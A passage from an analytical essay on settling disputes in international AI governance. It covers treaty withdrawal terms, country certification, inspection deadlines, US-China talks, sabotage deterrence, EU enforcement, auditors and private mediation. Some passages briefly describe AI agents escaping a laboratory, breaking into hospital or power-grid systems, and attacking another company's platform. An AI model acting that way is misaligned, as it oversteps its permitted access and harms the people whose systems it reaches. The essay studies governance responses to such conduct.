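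The right to leave is a safeguard against a body that exceeds its powers. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can withdraw on 90 days' notice. The AI draft requires 12 months' notice, and a departing country must hand over or destroy its large groups of chips and can still face Protective Actions after it leaves. Scher and colleagues include these terms because a country could otherwise join, build up its chip industry and then leave to make superintelligence. But if leaving means losing its AI industry, a country's threat to leave does little to restrain the Council.

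| Device | Dispute it limits | Dispute it may cause |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection goes ahead unless three quarters object | Refusal to comply: the accused cannot easily find enough votes to stop it | Overreach: the accused calls the request a fishing trip |
| Ruling stands unless all members reject it | Refusal to comply: the loser has no veto | Overreach: members cannot easily correct a bad ruling |
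| Opt-in jurisdiction | Jurisdiction: the court relies on consent | Jurisdiction: the parties disagree about what they accepted |
| Separate bodies for science and judgment | Evidence: governments cannot vote the facts away | Jurisdiction: each body claims questions that mix facts and policy |
| Fixed terms | Bias: officials need not please anyone to keep their jobs | Bias: governments fight over each new appointment |
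| Expiry dates | Overreach: temporary powers lapse | Refusal to comply: a government blocks renewal to escape scrutiny |
| Withdrawal | Overreach: members can leave a body they no longer trust | Refusal to comply: a member threatens to leave whenever it loses |

### Certifying countries instead of companies

A different design would avoid many of these disputes by keeping international inspectors out of most laboratories. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave national regulators to deal with companies. It would check whether a country's rules for frontier AI met an agreed minimum standard and whether its regulator applied them. Poorer countries could ask the organization to monitor firms for them.

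Members would enforce the standard through trade. They would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting advanced chips to them. If an uncertified country exported chatbots, along with shirts that its factories had designed with the same AI, members would refuse both.

International agreements often go unenforced because each member hopes others will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. Enforcement would then be the default, and governments would have to cooperate to avoid it.

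This works only if the certified countries make up a large enough market. Suppose a country earns 10 a year from AI trade with certified countries and 30 from trade with an uncertified superpower. If it has to choose, it will give up its certificate and keep the 30. If the figures were reversed, it would cut off the superpower. So a group of small economies could not begin by excluding the United States, and would probably need at least one of the large AI powers as a founder.

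Some international bodies already judge countries rather than companies. Ho and colleagues note that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, monitors whether countries adopt good rules and in some cases whether they enforce them. It can put a country on a public list for closer monitoring before asking members to take tougher measures. An AI certifier would need similar warnings, because withdrawing a whole country's certificate when its regulator excused one company would punish thousands of exporters who had nothing to do with it.

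Certification reduces disputes about spying, because foreign inspectors would seldom see a model or its code, but it creates disputes about evidence. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already uses public searches to rate countries' capacity for joint investigations, action against foreign providers and recognition of certificates. A country with good but unpublished rules could score badly on such a test, while one with an impressive law but no working regulator might score too well.

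Customs officers also can't tell by looking at a shirt whether its designer used AI from an uncertified country. The exporter could supply paperwork, but somebody would have to check it, and a government that wanted to protect its own shirt-makers would have a new excuse to turn away imported shirts.

The proposal also leaves out AI that a state builds under its own authority for the military or intelligence services. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds exemptions for defence and national security in many countries' AI rules, and warns that outsiders often cannot tell whether separate military rules exist. A government could put a company's project under its defence ministry and declare it exempt. The certifier would then have to decide whether the project was really military, with little access to the evidence.

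Certification moves much of the conflict to trade. An uncertified country could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the ban discriminates against it. Trager and colleagues devote an appendix to trade law. But the losing side might appeal to the WTO's appeals court, which has no judges, or defend the ban as a matter of national security, on which the United States does not accept WTO rulings. The excluded country could also respond with its own tariffs.

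Exchanging one kind of dispute for another may still be worthwhile, because a tariff dispute makes some goods more expensive, while a raid on a data centre could start a war. For civilian AI in countries that depend on foreign markets, certification would probably replace dangerous disputes with less dangerous ones. It would do much less about a secret military project or a superpower whose AI everybody else wants to buy.

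### How fast must a procedure be?

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, used efficiently, would take about two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ calculations. If training speeds up in proportion to the number of chips, 1,000 would take about 12 days and 10,000 about 28 hours. Satellites might well miss a hidden site with only 1,000 chips.

The draft gives an accused country five days to explain itself and, once the Council has ordered an inspection, another 24 hours to open the site. Even if the Council decided at once, six days would have passed, and a run on 1,000 chips would be about half finished. An accuser could save five days by requesting an inspection immediately. But the Council has no deadline for answering, so two governments that could not agree might delay the inspection until the run was over. The OPCW's 12-hour limit handles this better, because the inspection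 goes ahead if its council does nothing in that time.

A treaty can also require a pause before anyone knows who is right. At declared sites, the AI draft would let the technical body pause a run that showed worrying abilities, and owners would have to switch off chips whose use inspectors could not verify. A mistaken pause would cost money but would rarely do lasting harm. If an idle chip costs its owner $3 an hour, stopping 10,000 chips for six days costs about $4.3 million. A fund could repay an innocent developer, and the pause could end automatically after a week or so unless inspectors found evidence to justify it. Without that time limit, a government could use repeated complaints to slow a rival.

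Deadlines should depend on how easily somebody can undo a mistake. A technical body could order a pause within hours, inspectors could arrive within a day or two, and a panel could take several weeks to decide whether a country had broken the treaty. Confiscating chips should take longer, to allow time for a review. Bombing a data centre is the hardest decision to undo, yet Article XII would allow it before any ruling if the attacker considered the case urgent enough.

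The rules also need frequent revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for the three years between the draft's review conferences, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that would have taken 27 times as many calculations at the start. The treaty would restrict the research behind this trend, but probably could not stop all of it. The technical body would have to propose new limits at least every few months, and the Council would have to respond to them just as quickly.

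How quickly inspectors can enter a country also depends on whether it has arranged visas and entry points in advance. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have to name the places where inspectors may enter, but 51 of the 193 had not done so by the end of May 2025, according to the OPCW. Another 20 had not given it usable information about visas. A country that promised to admit AI inspectors within 24 hours could delay them for days by neglecting these arrangements, so the treaty should require each member to complete them before it receives any of the treaty's benefits.

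## Can rivals govern AI without an international authority?

The United States and China would have to give up some control to join a treaty with inspectors and a council, and neither has offered to. Instead, they can talk to each other directly, threaten each other's AI projects, or regulate companies at home. The companies can also hire outsiders to check their work. All these options avoid a quarrel over who runs an international body, but some leave nobody to settle the original dispute.

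### Direct agreement between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September 2026 during trade talks in the United States. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes the discussion as the first on AI under the two countries' trade mechanism. Officials from both countries had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024.

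On 25 September the White House announced that the United States and China would continue their dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use that name, but the Chinese statement kept "AI".

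Neither statement defined an incident or specified who would answer the call. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the channel would cover a stolen model, a break-in or a market crash. Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to Chinese state television, wrote in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the governments should settle how soon they must report, what information they must share, and what would happen if one of them kept quiet.

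The two governments have since made more promises without publishing any rules. On 10 November Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this commitment (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and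 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but no widely reported agreement had come out of it by early December. Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

Even a simple communication channel between rival governments could be useful. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. Suppose an American agent breaks into a Chinese power grid, and Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington ordered it. An American official calls to say it was an accident.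 Beijing expects such a call after 95% of accidents, but also after 80% of deliberate attacks, because an attacker would lie. The call lowers its suspicion only to about 27%. If the official also hands over the agent's logs and helps to shut it down, and Beijing expects a call with this help after 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, its suspicion falls to about 5%. The two governments would therefore gain most by agreeing in advance on what evidence to send with such a call.

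Rivals that govern AI without an international authority also have to take each other's calls. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Rivals have made demanding agreements without an outside authority. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's bases. They took complaints to a joint commission in which each side had an equal say. But the commission could not resolve a dispute that began in 2014, when the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. A neutral judge might not have saved the treaty, since Russia could have rejected the ruling, but the other countries that the missile threatened would have had an independent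 finding.

Mutual inspection is harder with AI because a rival's inspector might copy the model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

The AI dialogue also depends on the rest of the relationship between the two countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 and that they still disagree about American limits on chip exports. The same officials handle trade and AI, so they could exchange a concession on one for a concession on the other, but a quarrel over chips could also stop the safety talks. Other countries have no part in the arrangement. The September announcement would not require anyone to tell Australia if an American AI agent broke into another Australian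 database.

### The threat of sabotage

A government that doubts its rival's promises could threaten to wreck the rival's most dangerous AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

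If one country starts training a model that could give it lasting military dominance, its rival cannot safely wait to see whether the training succeeds. The rival could spy on the project, then secretly corrupt the training run, then attack the data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the building. If each government knows the other can do this, neither expects a bid for dominance to succeed, so neither has much reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already roughly in this position, because data centres are easy targets. They also think the threat would extend to a reckless project whose developer might lose control of the AI, since that would endanger the rival as well.

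The threat needs no treaty, court or shared trust. It can also restrain the strongest countries, which an agency with a few hundred inspectors cannot. But each government has to rely on its own spies to judge the other's project.

A nuclear power that relies on deterrence retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, but a government that relies on sabotage has to act before the danger appears. Suppose the government would lose 100 units if its rival achieved dominance, and expects to lose 20 through retaliation and damaged relations if it sabotages the rival's project. Sabotage is then worthwhile once it thinks the project has more than a 20% chance of success. If a secret cyberattack would reduce the expected loss to 5, a chance just over 5% is enough. When sabotage is deniable and the expected loss is small, the threat is more believable, but the government is also more willing to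 attack on weak evidence. If a country carries out 50 harmless training runs a year and its rival attacks 4% of them, it will suffer an average of two mistaken attacks a year.

Jason Ross Arnold made a related objection in "Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem" (2025). A government can count a rival's chips and data centres, but it may miss a better algorithm that lets the rival make rapid progress with the same hardware. It could therefore attack a harmless project and overlook a dangerous one. More spying would help, but the rival might mistake it for preparations to attack.

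Defenders can reply that a frontier project involves hundreds of people, whose messages and computers are hard to protect from a foreign intelligence agency. Spies would probably learn a good deal but would have trouble proving it to others without exposing their methods, so an attack might look unprovoked to the rest of the world.

Sabotage may only delay a determined government. The computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued its program. After the 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, outsiders knew less about its uranium than before. A few months' delay might matter more in AI, where the lead can change quickly, but a developer could restart from copies of its work stored in several places.

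The threat also does not restrain a government's own companies. VOA reported that Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November 2026 warning that people might be unable to keep control of superintelligent AI. Washington would need a regulator to prevent this at Meta, because it would not bomb the company's data centres.

Fear of a mistaken attack could give rivals a reason to accept inspections. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that rivals might eventually use AI-assisted inspections to show that a project is harmless without revealing its secrets. They would then need someone to build and run an inspection system that both sides trust.

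### National law with foreign reach

Governments can already punish companies, but no international AI body can. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital-rights lawyer, says that only a few AI companies and their home governments can slow the race, though she thinks the UN can help protect everyone else.

Regulators of a large market can also exert some control over foreign developers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including against foreign companies that sell in the EU. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

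Suppose a developer earns €60 billion a year worldwide, including €9 billion in the EU. The largest possible fine is €1.8 billion, or a fifth of its EU sales. The developer will probably obey to keep its European customers. A developer that earns €100 million in the EU would lose much less by leaving, and the Commission would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no European property. The EU therefore has the most power over the large American companies and much less over a Chinese developer that publishes its models for free.

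The Act also mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If an experimental agent escaped from a laboratory in California and broke into a hospital's computer systems in Lyon, the EU's rules for general-purpose models might not apply, although French criminal law would still cover the break-in.

European rules have already caused disputes between governments. In December 2025 the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, from entering the country for his part in regulating online platforms, which American officials called censorship. The United States could react the same way to a large European fine on an AI company. Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA.

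If the Commission fined OpenAI, the company could appeal to the EU's courts, which are independent of the Commission, and might well win. But Washington could object that European judges were deciding whether European officials had treated an American company fairly. The court is a third party in the company's dispute with the Commission, but not in a dispute between the US and the EU. Washington could complain to the WTO instead, but the EU could block a ruling against it by appealing to the WTO's appeals tribunal, which has no judges to hear the case.

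The American government has also quarrelled with its own states. Illinois has passed a law requiring outside audits of frontier developers. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that differing rules hold back American companies. The federal courts can decide a dispute between Washington and Illinois over such a law, and both would normally obey the ruling, but Washington and Brussels have no equivalent court for their disputes.

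US states might still try ideas that the federal government will not. Yuyuan Tantian reports that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, thinks California could build trust with China first and let others follow (Wallstreetcn). California could share testing methods with Chinese officials, but it could not make China a binding promise because the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties.

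### Overseers that companies hire or invite

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company and can examine its models before release. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026 and promised that Anthropic would adopt them without waiting for competitors. Stokel-Walker reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed his general idea of slowing down but did not help work out the details.

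An evaluator who works inside an AI company can see things that no satellite or power meter could show, such as a worrying result that engineers discussed and then ignored. But she depends on the company for her access. If she thinks a model is dangerous and the chief executive disagrees, what she can do depends on her contract. She has some power if it lets her warn a regulator and lets the company dismiss her only for misconduct, but she can do little more than resign if it requires her to keep quiet.

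The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, gives auditors a similar role. On 3 December officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board meet by the January date to review whether the company has kept to the Accord.

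The audits could catch careless mistakes, and the dates make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor. They do less about deliberate evasion, because the company chooses the auditor and its own board reviews the result. If an auditing firm earns all its revenue in equal shares from five AI companies, failing one of them could cost it 20% of that revenue. Chinese developers have not signed, and Beijing is unlikely to accept a report from an auditor OpenAI hired under an agreement with Trump.

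Private regulators licensed by the government would have more independence. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private organisations to set safety standards. It would have protected developers that met those standards from lawsuits over harmful uses of their models. A committee held the bill back that year, policy researcher Anton Leicht reports in the Dispatch article *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*.

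Leicht sees the appeal, since a small private organisation might understand new technology better than a ministry. But he compares such regulators to the credit rating agencies that gave risky loans high ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He also points out that the scheme works only if developers fear lawsuits. A developer that expects its next model to change history may not worry much about a court case several years later, and a private regulator could not stop the release. Leicht thinks lawmakers who rely on private regulators may lose touch with the technology, so he would use these regulators only if governments improved their own expertise at the same time.

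The comparison with rating agencies is strongest if developers can choose the most lenient regulator. An attorney general could revoke the licence of a regulator that approved everything, but would need independent experts to notice.

Companies could also take incidents to private mediators. JAMS's *AI-on-AI Incidents* recommends mediation for cases such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. JAMS sells mediation and arbitration, so it would profit, but its argument is serious. Only a few engineers on each side may understand what happened, and paying damages does not prevent the next incident. In private sessions, neutral experts could help both companies agree on the facts without publishing their secrets. The companies could then sign binding commitments on testing and on how quickly to warn each other.

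JAMS concedes that mediation cannot replace a public investigation or protect people who are not taking part. If two companies settled privately, a hospital whose data the same agent had stolen might never hear about it.

Arbitration would give the winner an award that courts in more than 170 countries will generally enforce under the 1958 New York Convention. A company that won in Singapore, for example, could ask a German court to seize the loser's property in Germany. But both companies have to agree to arbitrate, and an AI agent may break into a system whose owner has never dealt with the agent's developer. Cloud companies could solve part of this problem by requiring all their customers to accept arbitration in advance. Arbitration would not help in disputes with a state, which would probably refuse to let a private arbitrator decide whether its army's AI had attacked a foreign power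 grid.

*Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) proposes that AI companies set up their own courts, each with five to seven full-time judges, to interpret the rules they write for their models. One example is a model that discovers a chemical manufacturer is hiding pollution and has to decide whether to refuse further work or warn the authorities. Users could flag a disputed answer, outsiders could submit arguments, and the company would publish the judges' reasons and use them to train later models.

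Darmon and Reed would keep the judges inside the company because the judges need technical knowledge and a ruling has to change the model. They contrast this with the Oversight Board that Meta set up outside the company to review its decisions about posts. They say the board has decided fewer than 250 cases in five years, and they complain that Meta can reject its recommendations, though Meta has promised to obey its rulings on individual posts. Judges inside the company would probably be faster and better informed, and they could make a model's behaviour more predictable. But they would be judging their own employer. That may be acceptable when a customer complains that a model was too cautious, but a foreign government would have no reason to treat them as neutral.

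### Does the third party come back?

Supporters of an international body can reply that most of these alternatives also rely on a third party. An auditor, an evaluator and a European judge can all be biased, get the facts wrong or exceed their powers. If the regress argument rules out an international inspector, it should rule out these third parties too.

| Arrangement | Who establishes the facts | Who has the last word |
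|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and channel | Each government | Nobody |
| Threat of sabotage | Each government's spies | Nobody |
| EU rules | The Commission, or experts it appoints | The EU's courts |
| White House Accord | An auditor whom the company hires | The company |
| Licensed private regulators | The regulator | The regulator, while it keeps its licence |
| Private mediation | Experts whom both sides accept | The parties, who can refuse to settle |

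The reply works well against someone who would accept private auditors but rejects an international inspectorate because third parties create disputes. Private auditors create disputes too. There are usually fewer about jurisdiction, because the company has agreed to the audit, but more about bias, because the company is paying for it. Whether that is an improvement depends on whom the auditor has to convince. A report from an American firm might satisfy American customers but not the Chinese government.

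An auditor has much less power than a global agency that controlled chip supplies would have. A company can replace its auditor, and if all the auditors in one country become corrupt, people elsewhere can rely on their own. The agency would be much harder to escape. Someone could therefore consistently accept auditors and reject the agency, as long as they objected to concentrated power and not to third parties as such.

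Rivals can restrain each other's AI development without a third party, either by direct agreement or by sabotage. American and Soviet officials inspected each other's missile bases and argued about the results for years without a neutral judge. A government can sabotage a rival's data centre without asking anyone else to confirm its suspicions. Neither method creates disputes about a third party, but the rivals can still disagree about the facts, and that disagreement can end in a broken treaty or an attack.

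National law gives companies a judge they have to obey, but it provides no neutral judge when two governments disagree about a company, because each government has its own regulators and courts.

Two rivals can also create a common inspectorate themselves. Argentina and Brazil both ran secretive nuclear programmes until the 1980s, and in 1991 they founded an agency called ABACC to inspect them. Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian ones, so each country knows its own sites will be treated the same way. The United States and China could similarly place pairs of evaluators, one from each country, in both countries' AI laboratories. Argentina and Brazil had an easier task, because neither had a bomb and both had recently replaced military rulers with elected ones. They also agreed in 1991 to let the IAEA inspect them, which gave other countries a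 reason to believe the results.
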